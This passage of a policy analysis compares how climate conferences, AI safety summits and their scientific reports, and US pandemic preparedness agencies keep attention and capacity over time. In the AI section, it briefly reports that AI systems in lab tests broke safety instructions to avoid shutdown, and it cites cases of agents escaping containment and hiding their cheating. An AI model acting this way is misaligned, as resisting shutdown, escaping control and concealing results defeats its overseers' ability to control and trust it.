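Wozniak and colleagues call COPs staged events. For two weeks, journalists work beside officials and campaigners, and earlier interviews at four conferences suggested that these groups produce the messages together. The arrangement gives journalists good access to the subject, but it also lets the host direct attention to the topics it prefers.

At COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, Turkey provided the president and Australia led the negotiations. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), they made electrification a main theme, and about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of final energy consumption from electricity by 2035. The two governments' proposed closing agreement, the "Antalya pact", did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change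 rejected it.

Observers disagree about who was to blame for the collapse of the host's pact. Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union for insisting on language about fossil fuels, and they report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weaknesses. Carbon Brief gives more weight to what the text left out. The talks ended two days late and became the longest COP on record. Although the host could choose which pledges to promote, the collapse became the main story.

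### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The two climate calendars do not align well. An IPCC cycle takes about seven years, and the global stocktake takes place every five. If both ran exactly on schedule, they would end in the same year once every 35 years. In 2017 the panel considered three remedies: shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping the seven-year cycle and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The task group on the question deadlocked.

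Governments must now decide whether the seventh assessment should be ready for the 2028 stocktake. At an IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced the possible timetables to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
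| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the physical science report would be ready under every option by June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. Under options 1 and 4, ministers would still have all three reports at COP33 later that year. Under option 3, they would take stock of climate action without new assessments of impacts or mitigation.

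Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a faster schedule would make the reviews less rigorous and leave developing countries too little time to take part.

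Some evidence supports the argument about participation, although oil exporters may also prefer a stocktake without a fresh report on cutting emissions. When the panel resumed its meeting online in December, more than 30 African countries warned that unreliable electricity and internet would make it hard to attend, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. But the least developed countries, which probably find the reviews hardest to staff, are asking for the faster timetable.

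The IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row at which governments failed to agree on a timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, warned that all the reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if a decision was made before the end of 2026. In December, governments put the decision off until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, so by Skea's reckoning at least part of the assessment will miss the stocktake.

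The dispute also nearly stopped the panel's work. Some countries objected to budget proposals because they thought the figures favoured a particular timetable. The panel's trust fund was already paying out more than it received, but the more immediate problem was that, without an agreed budget, the secretariat could not spend even the money it had on author meetings and everyday work. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks describes the result as a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, thought the panel's own announcement too optimistic.

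The IPCC is a standing body with almost forty years of experience, but it cannot work without its members' consent. Consensus gives the reports much of their authority, but it also lets a few governments hold up the whole process.

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from both the IPCC and the UN climate convention as soon as possible (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The American exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January, and the exit from the convention follows in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

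Both processes have continued without American support. The conference also gave the policy's opponents a forum. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives travelled to Antalya to argue for renewed cooperation, though they had no power to bring the United States back.

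## Reports and summits on a fixed calendar: AI since 2023

AI has two calendars, and both pair a scientific report with a meeting of governments, an arrangement copied from the climate process. The older one combines the International AI Safety Report with a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the newer one, run by the United Nations, a scientific panel reports to a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither has been through a slump in public attention like the one that followed the Copenhagen climate summit. The AI summits continued through a shallow dip in public concern in 2024 and 2025, but their agenda changed considerably.

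### How safety lost its place at the summits

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or failures of control.

South Korea dropped "safety" from the title of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed the leaders' declaration. Yet the summit produced the series' most practical safety result. Sixteen companies promised to publish their rules for handling severe risks before the next summit, and Meta and Amazon published theirs within days of that summit in February 2025. Nobody could have punished a company for being late, so the deadline itself probably helped get the rules published.

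France called its meeting that month the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement in which "safe" was one of seven adjectives describing the AI they wanted. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the British government complained that the text was too vague about governance and national security. India then held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where one of seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

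The number of signatures rose as the warnings softened. This was partly because later hosts invited more countries, but a text that requires little of governments is also easier to sign.

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is therefore somewhat more prominent than it was in New Delhi. However, the gap between summits has grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen.

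On this record, the summits' agenda followed public concern more than it sustained that concern. The word "safety" was in the summit's title in 2023, when concern peaked, and disappeared as concern dipped. It returned in November 2026, when concern was near its new high and Barbados and the UN held an extra meeting called the Special Summit on AI Safety. Public opinion may not have been the cause, since France and India both had AI industries to promote and the American government changed hands three weeks before the Paris summit. Either way, the summits have kept AI on the official agenda much more successfully than AI risk.

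### A report that governments do not approve

The nations at Bletchley also mandated a series of scientific reports (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs the series. His team published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

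More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The British government commissions the report, and the UK institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

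Governments do not approve the AI report line by line, as delegates do with each IPCC summary. This is the largest departure from the climate model. The advantage is that a government can withhold its backing without delaying the report. The United States backed the first full report and declined to back the second, which still came out in time for the New Delhi summit. At the IPCC, a few governments have been able to hold up a timetable for years. The disadvantage is that any government can dispute the science at the next summit without contradicting itself, because none has accepted the findings sentence by sentence.

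### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments agreed to create the UN's scientific panel in 2024, in an agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set the panel's terms in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote that August. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must write one report a year that informs policy without prescribing it, and present it at the Global Dialogue. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

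The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Unlike the IPCC, the Assembly could proceed despite a powerful member's objection.

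The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its members described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. They found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also noted that safety testing relies largely on methods AI companies design and results they choose to share.

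Catastrophic risk is only part of the report, which also covers jobs, education, culture, children's safety and the gap between rich and poor countries. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

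The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the report came out. Over two days it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser. The meeting ended with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs.

The preparations showed how easily safety can lose priority when governments set the agenda. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' preference is understandable, since most have no frontier AI company to regulate and many fear missing out on the technology altogether.

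### The AI calendars beside the climate calendar

The two tables compare the reports and then the meetings.

| | IPCC assessments | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Permanent panel, founded in 1988 | Request from the countries at Bletchley | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers, mostly nominated by governments | Over 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts with three-year terms |
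| Government approval | Line by line for the summaries | None | None |
| Budget | Trust fund, with a budget that members must agree | British government | Existing UN resources and gifts |
| Secretariat | Its own | Inside the UK institute | Inside a UN office |
| Next date | Timetable still in dispute | No date of its own; past editions preceded summits | May 2027 |

| | COP | AI summits | Global Dialogue |
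|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Treaty of 1992 | Host's invitation | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Author of the final text | Governments, by consensus | Host, with the countries willing to sign | Two co-chairs |
| Government approval | Required from every party | Voluntary signature | None for the summary |
| Budget | Treaty members and host | Host | Existing UN resources and gifts |
| Secretariat | Permanent, in Bonn | None | Inside the UN Secretariat |
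| Next date | 2027, then yearly | June 2027; a host for 2028 | May 2027; nothing after that |

The UN panel's members describe it as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI, and they hope its scientific character will make its findings "resilient to political cycles". Its legal position is weaker than that suggests, because the members' terms end in February 2029 and the panel's future is subject to review. The resolution schedules Dialogues only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the General Assembly to decide, in a review during the session that opens in September 2027, whether either body continues. Unlike the climate conference, which continues by default, the Dialogue will lapse unless governments renew it. If public interest in AI fell sharply before the review, the Dialogue's supporters would have to win renewal while attention was low.

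Funding is a second weakness. The resolution calls for the UN to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites donations. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and says it could not have done its work without them. The report lists 21 supporting staff, including nine rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN system and two people responsible for fundraising and logistics. The panel can draw on the UN's permanent staff, but few people seem to work only on the report, so the panel would retain less expertise than its number of members suggests.

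The two reports also depend on some of the same people and evidence. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its findings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The overlap also means that if Britain stopped paying for the Safety Report, part of its work could continue at the UN.

### Whether the dates bring attention to risk

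Researchers have counted newspaper articles on climate change week by week and can show how much a conference raises coverage. Nobody seems to have published such a count for the AI summits or reports, and the other available evidence is a poor substitute.

One substitute is to see who covered a report when it appeared. Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026) covered the UN panel's findings for the technology site Engadget on the day of release. Xinhua published *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) within hours, and Euronews published *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026) the next day. Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026) covered the report on 6 July, as the Dialogue opened. The timing of that last article suggests that scheduling a meeting just after a report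 can make the same findings news twice.

Four articles are very weak evidence, though, because they leave out every outlet that ignored the report and cannot show how much the outlets that covered it would have written about AI risk that week anyway. The evidence about the February 2026 Safety Report is weaker still. Dear Hueman (2026), a blog with no named author, claims that the report had produced no front-page headlines after two weeks, but does not list the newspapers it checked.

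Opinion polls offer a slightly better test of whether the summits raised public concern. In YouGov's surveys, American concern about AI ending the human race fell in the year after Bletchley, despite the Seoul summit. It was hardly higher a month after Paris, but recovered by June 2025 with no summit in between. Polls this far apart would miss a rise that lasted a few weeks, which is all that climate conferences produce, but they make it unlikely that the early summits raised American concern for long.

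The new high in 2026 does not fit the calendar either. It came in September, two months after the Geneva meeting, and followed a resignation and a series of incidents. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given that month, Bengio described a "global awakening" and linked it to recent cases in which companies' AI agents had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He was chair of one report and co-chair of the other, so he had good reason to credit the reports if he thought they had caused it.

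In the same month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Assembly meets every September whatever is in the news, so leaders already had a place to speak when the incidents alarmed them. The figure counts speeches rather than news coverage, and the concerns covered much more than catastrophe.

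AI reports may yet attract attention. The IPCC's publications also had no clear effect on German newspapers at first. AI gets so much business coverage that a two-day summit may be harder to detect in total coverage than a climate conference.

### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The chair and lead writers of the Safety Report accept that a yearly edition is too slow. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were issuing a short "Key Update" nine months after their first full report. In January, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, with a 50% success rate. By August, they could complete tasks that take a person over two hours at the same success rate.

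A report of this kind goes out of date quickly. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. Between yearly reports, it would grow by a factor of between 3.3 and 8. Publishing every six months would cut that to between 1.8 and 2.8, so a reader at the end of the interval would still be behind, but by much less.

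Interim publications have already shortened the cycle. Bengio's team published a second Key Update, on managing the risks, six weeks after the first. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports its finding that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain whether the frameworks worked. The next full report followed ten weeks later, and the UN's preliminary report five months after that. The UN panel also plans single-subject briefs between its yearly reports, starting with topics such as the environment and child safety.

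More frequent reports would shorten the wait between a finding and its summary, but researchers would not make the finding any sooner. A panel that reviews existing research cannot report a danger before someone has studied it, and outside researchers usually cannot study a model before the company releases it. More frequent reports also take more time from experts who have other jobs.

Being somewhat out of date matters less when a report's purpose is to keep an issue alive, because the report still gives ministers a reason to discuss AI risk and researchers a reason to review the field. If public attention faded because progress in AI had slowed, a yearly edition would be frequent enough.

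### Dependence on the next host

A summit series with no treaty or secretariat needs a new volunteer host each time. Switzerland said in January 2026 that it was willing to host the 2027 summit and had secured the money, but the final decision had to wait for the New Delhi summit in February, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The host then chooses the theme, appoints the organisers and pays. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

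So far a country has always volunteered to host, and Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will do so in 2028. Six million francs is a small sum for a wealthy country to spend on a gathering of world leaders. The greater danger is that the summits will continue but a host will fill the programme with subjects other than catastrophic risk. At the climate conference, unfinished items stay on the agenda even if the host neglects them. AI summits have no such rule, so France and India were not obliged to continue the work on catastrophic risk that Britain had begun.

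The UN faces a similar problem when its leadership changes. At the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the deadline. The summit's own call to action had "safety" in its title but urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

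Britain has now proposed to use a different calendar, that of the G20, the group of major economies, whose presidency it holds in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

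The G20 has some advantages over the AI summits. Its leaders meet every year in any case, and its members include both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". The plan may also delay protective action at home. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. The G20 also has no permanent secretariat. South Korea takes over the presidency in 2028 and will decide how much time the compact gets.

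## Standing capacity: pandemic preparedness agencies

Summits can keep pandemics on the official agenda, but supplying masks and vaccines depends on standing capacity, meaning the stockpiles, laboratories, contracts and trained staff that a government pays for before it needs them. Expertise alone is not enough, because a virologist may know how to test for a new virus but have no laboratory that can run thousands of tests a day. Standing capacity also costs far more than keeping pandemics on the agenda, and it decays unless it is renewed, because masks expire, technicians take other jobs, and companies lose interest in products that only governments buy.

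### Panic and neglect as a claim about budgets

Public health officials often describe their funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money arrives during an outbreak and dwindles afterwards. Scott Harris, Alabama's state health officer, gave a small-scale example in an interview with Trust for America's Health (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for public health spending. A tuberculosis outbreak brings attention and money, but once health workers control the outbreak, people ask why they are still paying for a tuberculosis programme. When the next outbreak comes, the department has to start again.

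The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has given grants to state and local health departments through the Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) programme since 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025) lists 62 recipients, which use the money for laboratory testing, disease surveillance and emergency planning, among other things.

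Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* puts the grants at $940 million in fiscal 2002. To compare that with a later year, one has to convert it to later prices. The US consumer price index averaged 179.9 in 2002 and 313.7 in 2024, so in 2024 prices the first grants were worth:

$940 million × (313.7 ÷ 179.9) = $1,639 million

The 2024 grants came to $735 million, 22% less than in 2002 before inflation and 55% less after it (735 ÷ 1,639 = 0.45). Trust for America's Health (2024) puts the loss at about half between 2003, when the grants were $918 million, and 2023.

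The table applies the same conversion to other years. The figures for 2010, 2013 and 2014 come from CDC (2010), HHS (the federal health department) and CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (PHEP) Program*. The 2026 figure comes from Trust for America's Health (2026).

| Fiscal year | Grants, $ million | In 2024 prices | Attacks and outbreaks at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
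| 2002 | 940 | 1,639 | September 11 and anthrax, 2001; SARS, 2003 |
| 2010 | 698 | 1,004 | Swine flu, 2009–10 |
| 2013 | 584 | 786 | No large American outbreak |
| 2014 | 612 | 811 | Ebola in West Africa |
| 2016 | 651 | 851 | Zika |
| 2023 | 735 | 757 | End of the COVID-19 emergency |
| 2024 | 735 | 735 | Bird flu in dairy cattle |
| 2026 | 735 | below 735 | Ebola in Congo |

Some of these figures are amounts awarded and others are amounts appropriated, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall trend is clear. Nearly all of the decline had happened by 2013, when the grants had lost 52% of their original value. They rose by about 8% in real terms between 2013 and 2016, but after COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, they were worth less than in 2016.

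That is one panic followed by a long decline, rather than a repeating cycle. Later panics led to emergency funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) finds that CDC's regular funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, not adjusted for inflation, while Congress often added one-time sums for particular outbreaks. A health department can use one-time money to buy test kits, but hiring a permanent microbiologist with it is risky because the salary continues after the money runs out.

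In March 2025, for example, HHS moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in CDC grants left over from the pandemic, including $8.9 billion for epidemiology and laboratories. Harris told Trust for America's Health that his department lost about $190 million overnight and had no funding for about 140 posts. A court later blocked the cancellations in the states that had sued.

When a grant shrinks, readiness does not necessarily fall in proportion. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, many of the roughly 2,000 American laboratories used the early grant money to upgrade equipment and computer networks, which they would not need to buy every year. But they also hired staff, whose salaries were a recurring expense.

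The cycle is harder to find in international financing. *Follow the money* counted more than $165 billion in international financing for preparedness between 2016 and 2022 and found that it flowed fairly steadily, apart from a jump in vaccination spending in 2022. But that period began just after one epidemic and ended during another, so it included no long stretch of low attention.

Neglect was also uneven within the United States. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the CDC's funding for prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while prevention research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew between 2008 and 2019. The country therefore entered the pandemic with growing research and shrinking response capacity, and in 2020 it generally did better at research than at response.

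### Four bodies before COVID-19

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests that have too few ordinary customers to be profitable. It is part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an agency within the US Department of Health and Human Services. GHTC, a coalition of global health research groups, traces both to the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Congress passed in 2006. A related fund, Project BioShield, buys finished products for the national stockpile. Much of the early work concerned anthrax and smallpox rather than natural outbreaks.

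BARDA survived the years between emergencies with support from both parties. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes such support as usual for health security programmes after 2001. In 2020 BARDA's contract staff and legal powers were ready for use, and much of the money for Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, went through BARDA.

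No law established the White House's global health security office. President Obama created it within the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, after the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, dissolved it and moved some of its staff to a directorate that also dealt with weapons proliferation. Former officials disagree about whether he closed the office or merged it. The office left behind a 69-page playbook for responding to outbreaks, which the Trump administration did not follow in 2020.

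The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international fund for vaccine development. Governments and foundations launched it in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic had shown how few vaccines were ready for trials. COVID-19 appeared only three years later, so CEPI's record is little evidence of whether such a fund can survive a long lull in public attention. But CEPI had already paid an Oxford team to work on a vaccine against MERS, another coronavirus disease, and it was funding three COVID-19 vaccine projects within two weeks after the COVID-19 virus's genome was published.

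The World Health Organization (WHO) works through the International Health Regulations, which its member states revised in 2005, after SARS. States must now maintain the means to detect dangerous outbreaks and report them quickly, but WHO cannot punish a country that fails to do so. The regulations easily stayed in force when public attention faded, since keeping a treaty takes little effort. WHO used them to declare an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took no strong measures until March.

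### Vaccine research done before the pandemic

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that work done in quiet years can help later. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike before it changes shape. In 2017, scientists at NIH and several universities reported that two small changes to the MERS spike would hold it in that earlier shape.

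Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020. NIH and Moderna applied the same two changes and settled on a vaccine design within two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, authorised a week earlier, used the same changes. BARDA had also supported Moderna's work on a Zika vaccine since 2016, which gave the company practice with messenger RNA (mRNA). Both COVID-19 vaccines use this genetic material to make the body produce the spike.

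The world would still have had vaccines without the spike research. Oxford and AstraZeneca used an unmodified spike, and Chinese manufacturers used killed virus, a decades-old method. These vaccines also arrived within about a year, but most trials found them less effective at preventing illness than those with the modified spike. The spike research therefore probably did more to improve the vaccines than to make them possible. But Oxford's vaccine also drew on research from before the pandemic, including the team's work on MERS, so a world without any earlier research would have done worse than this comparison suggests.

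Funding for the spike research did not depend on fear of a pandemic. Some of the same scientists had first learned to stabilise a viral protein while studying RSV, a common infection that puts many infants in hospital, so their laboratories and skills were useful every year.

### Masks, ventilators and tests

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, gave out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the government never replaced most of them. In March 2020 officials said the stockpile held about 12 million usable masks, about a third of one per cent of the 3.5 billion that HHS estimated a severe year-long pandemic would require.

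The government's attempt to prepare a supply of ventilators shows how a standing contract can fail. In 2010 BARDA hired Newport Medical, a small California company, to design a cheap portable model. A larger manufacturer bought Newport in 2012 and got out of the contract in 2014. BARDA then turned to Philips, but the stockpile had received none of the new ventilators when the pandemic began.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the failure of the first American COVID-19 test. CDC designed a test quickly and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February 2020. Many laboratories then found that one component gave positive results in samples without the virus, probably because of contamination at CDC. Until 29 February, regulators required other laboratories to get authorisation before using their own tests. For most of that month, the country relied on a single supplier even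 though it had hundreds of capable laboratories.

Specialists had warned for years that the mask reserve was too small, but a high overall score for preparedness could hide such weaknesses. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second. Both later had higher death rates than most rich countries. Counting laboratories, plans and stockpiles is evidently a poor way to predict whether a government will use them well.

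### The same bodies in 2026

Congress gave BARDA $1,050 million for 2026, up from $1,015 million, according to ASPR (2026). ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes cutting that by 38%, to $654 million. Yet CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that ASPR estimates BARDA's needs at $33.2 billion over three years, while funding at 2026 levels would provide $5.3 billion. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) states that the estimate does not replace the president's request. Agencies have an interest in high estimates, but a sixfold gap is hard to attribute to self-interest alone.

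BARDA also lost some of the work that had been most useful in 2020. Roll Call (2025) reported that HHS began to phase out BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025, including those against COVID-19 and bird flu. But BARDA still starts new programmes. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition, now worth $150 million, for drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

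At the White House, President Biden restored the NSC office in 2021. Congress then created a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, according to Think Global Health. When the new office opened in 2023, it took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, and the NSC's head of global health security became its first director (AABB, 2023).

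NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the White House pandemic preparedness office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. Biden's appointees had left, and Gerald Parker, the Trump administration's choice to lead the office, resigned in July 2025 (STAT, *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*). In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak, the administration put Sara Brenner, an official on loan from HHS, in charge of the otherwise empty office and returned one biosecurity specialist to the NSC.

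Thin staffing has delayed at least one policy. In 2025 President Trump ordered new guidelines on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. A year later the guidelines had not appeared, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible for coordinating them kept leaving.

CEPI is in better shape. In September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $106 million from Norway and up to $134 million from Britain towards its 2027–2031 plan. Its main test this year is an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September. Scientists identified the virus in 2007, but no vaccine against it is licensed. CEPI is now supporting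 five candidates. One of them had yet to finish laboratory and animal testing in August, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but no country can sign it yet. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that the agreement opens for signature only once members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting products. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to vaccines, drugs and tests. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that developing countries want drug companies to sign binding contracts so that access does not depend on goodwill.

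Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September they still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. That month, one of the agreement's architects warned that the agreement could lose momentum if talks were delayed (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. The yearly World Health Assembly keeps the annex on the agenda, much as the climate conference does with unfinished items, but it cannot make governments agree.

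### What predicted survival

| Body | Legal basis | Money | Outside beneficiaries | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Statute, 2006 | Yearly line from Congress | Drug and vaccine companies | Working, without most mRNA projects |
| White House office | Presidential decision, then statute from 2022 | Mainly staff costs | None that it pays | One official |
| CEPI | Association under Norwegian law | Pledges from governments and foundations | Vaccine developers | Working, raising money to 2031 |
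| WHO rules | Treaty | Each country's own budget | None directly | In force, with the new agreement unsigned |

Statutes protected these agencies less than one might expect. The White House office had one and still lost its entire staff. BARDA's budget rose even though many provisions of its law expired in September 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2025) and an attempt to renew the law failed in late 2024 (GHTC). The White House office's statute did allow the administration to reopen it without asking Congress for anything. Lewis found that American agencies with a statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those without one, but his method would count the White House office as surviving throughout the year it had no staff.

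A budget line with defenders in Congress gave more protection. For 2026 the administration asked to cut the PHEP grants from $735 million to $350 million and to end ASPR as a separate agency, and Congress did neither. BARDA's contractors also lobby for its budget, and a coalition that includes such companies, the Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), asked Congress to give BARDA $1.4 billion for 2026. But industry support did not save the mRNA projects, and funding for a similar preparedness programme fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016, even though hospitals benefit from it.

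Distance from the White House also seems to matter. The White House office lost its staff or stopped being a separate office under two administrations that had inherited it from the other party, and neither president needed a vote in Congress to do this. CEPI was safer from American politics because its money comes from several governments and foundations. But four bodies are too few to separate these explanations, since BARDA had a law, a budget, contractors and some distance from the president.

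A secure budget does not guarantee that an agency keeps its staff. Congress held CDC's funding at about $9.1 billion for 2026, but Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) found that by May the agency had lost about 3,600 staff, or 28% of its workforce, since the end of fiscal 2024. Katherine Wells, who runs the health department in Lubbock, Texas, told the group in 2025 that only the next emergency would show exactly what was missing.

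## Abolition and absorption: two American agencies that were closed

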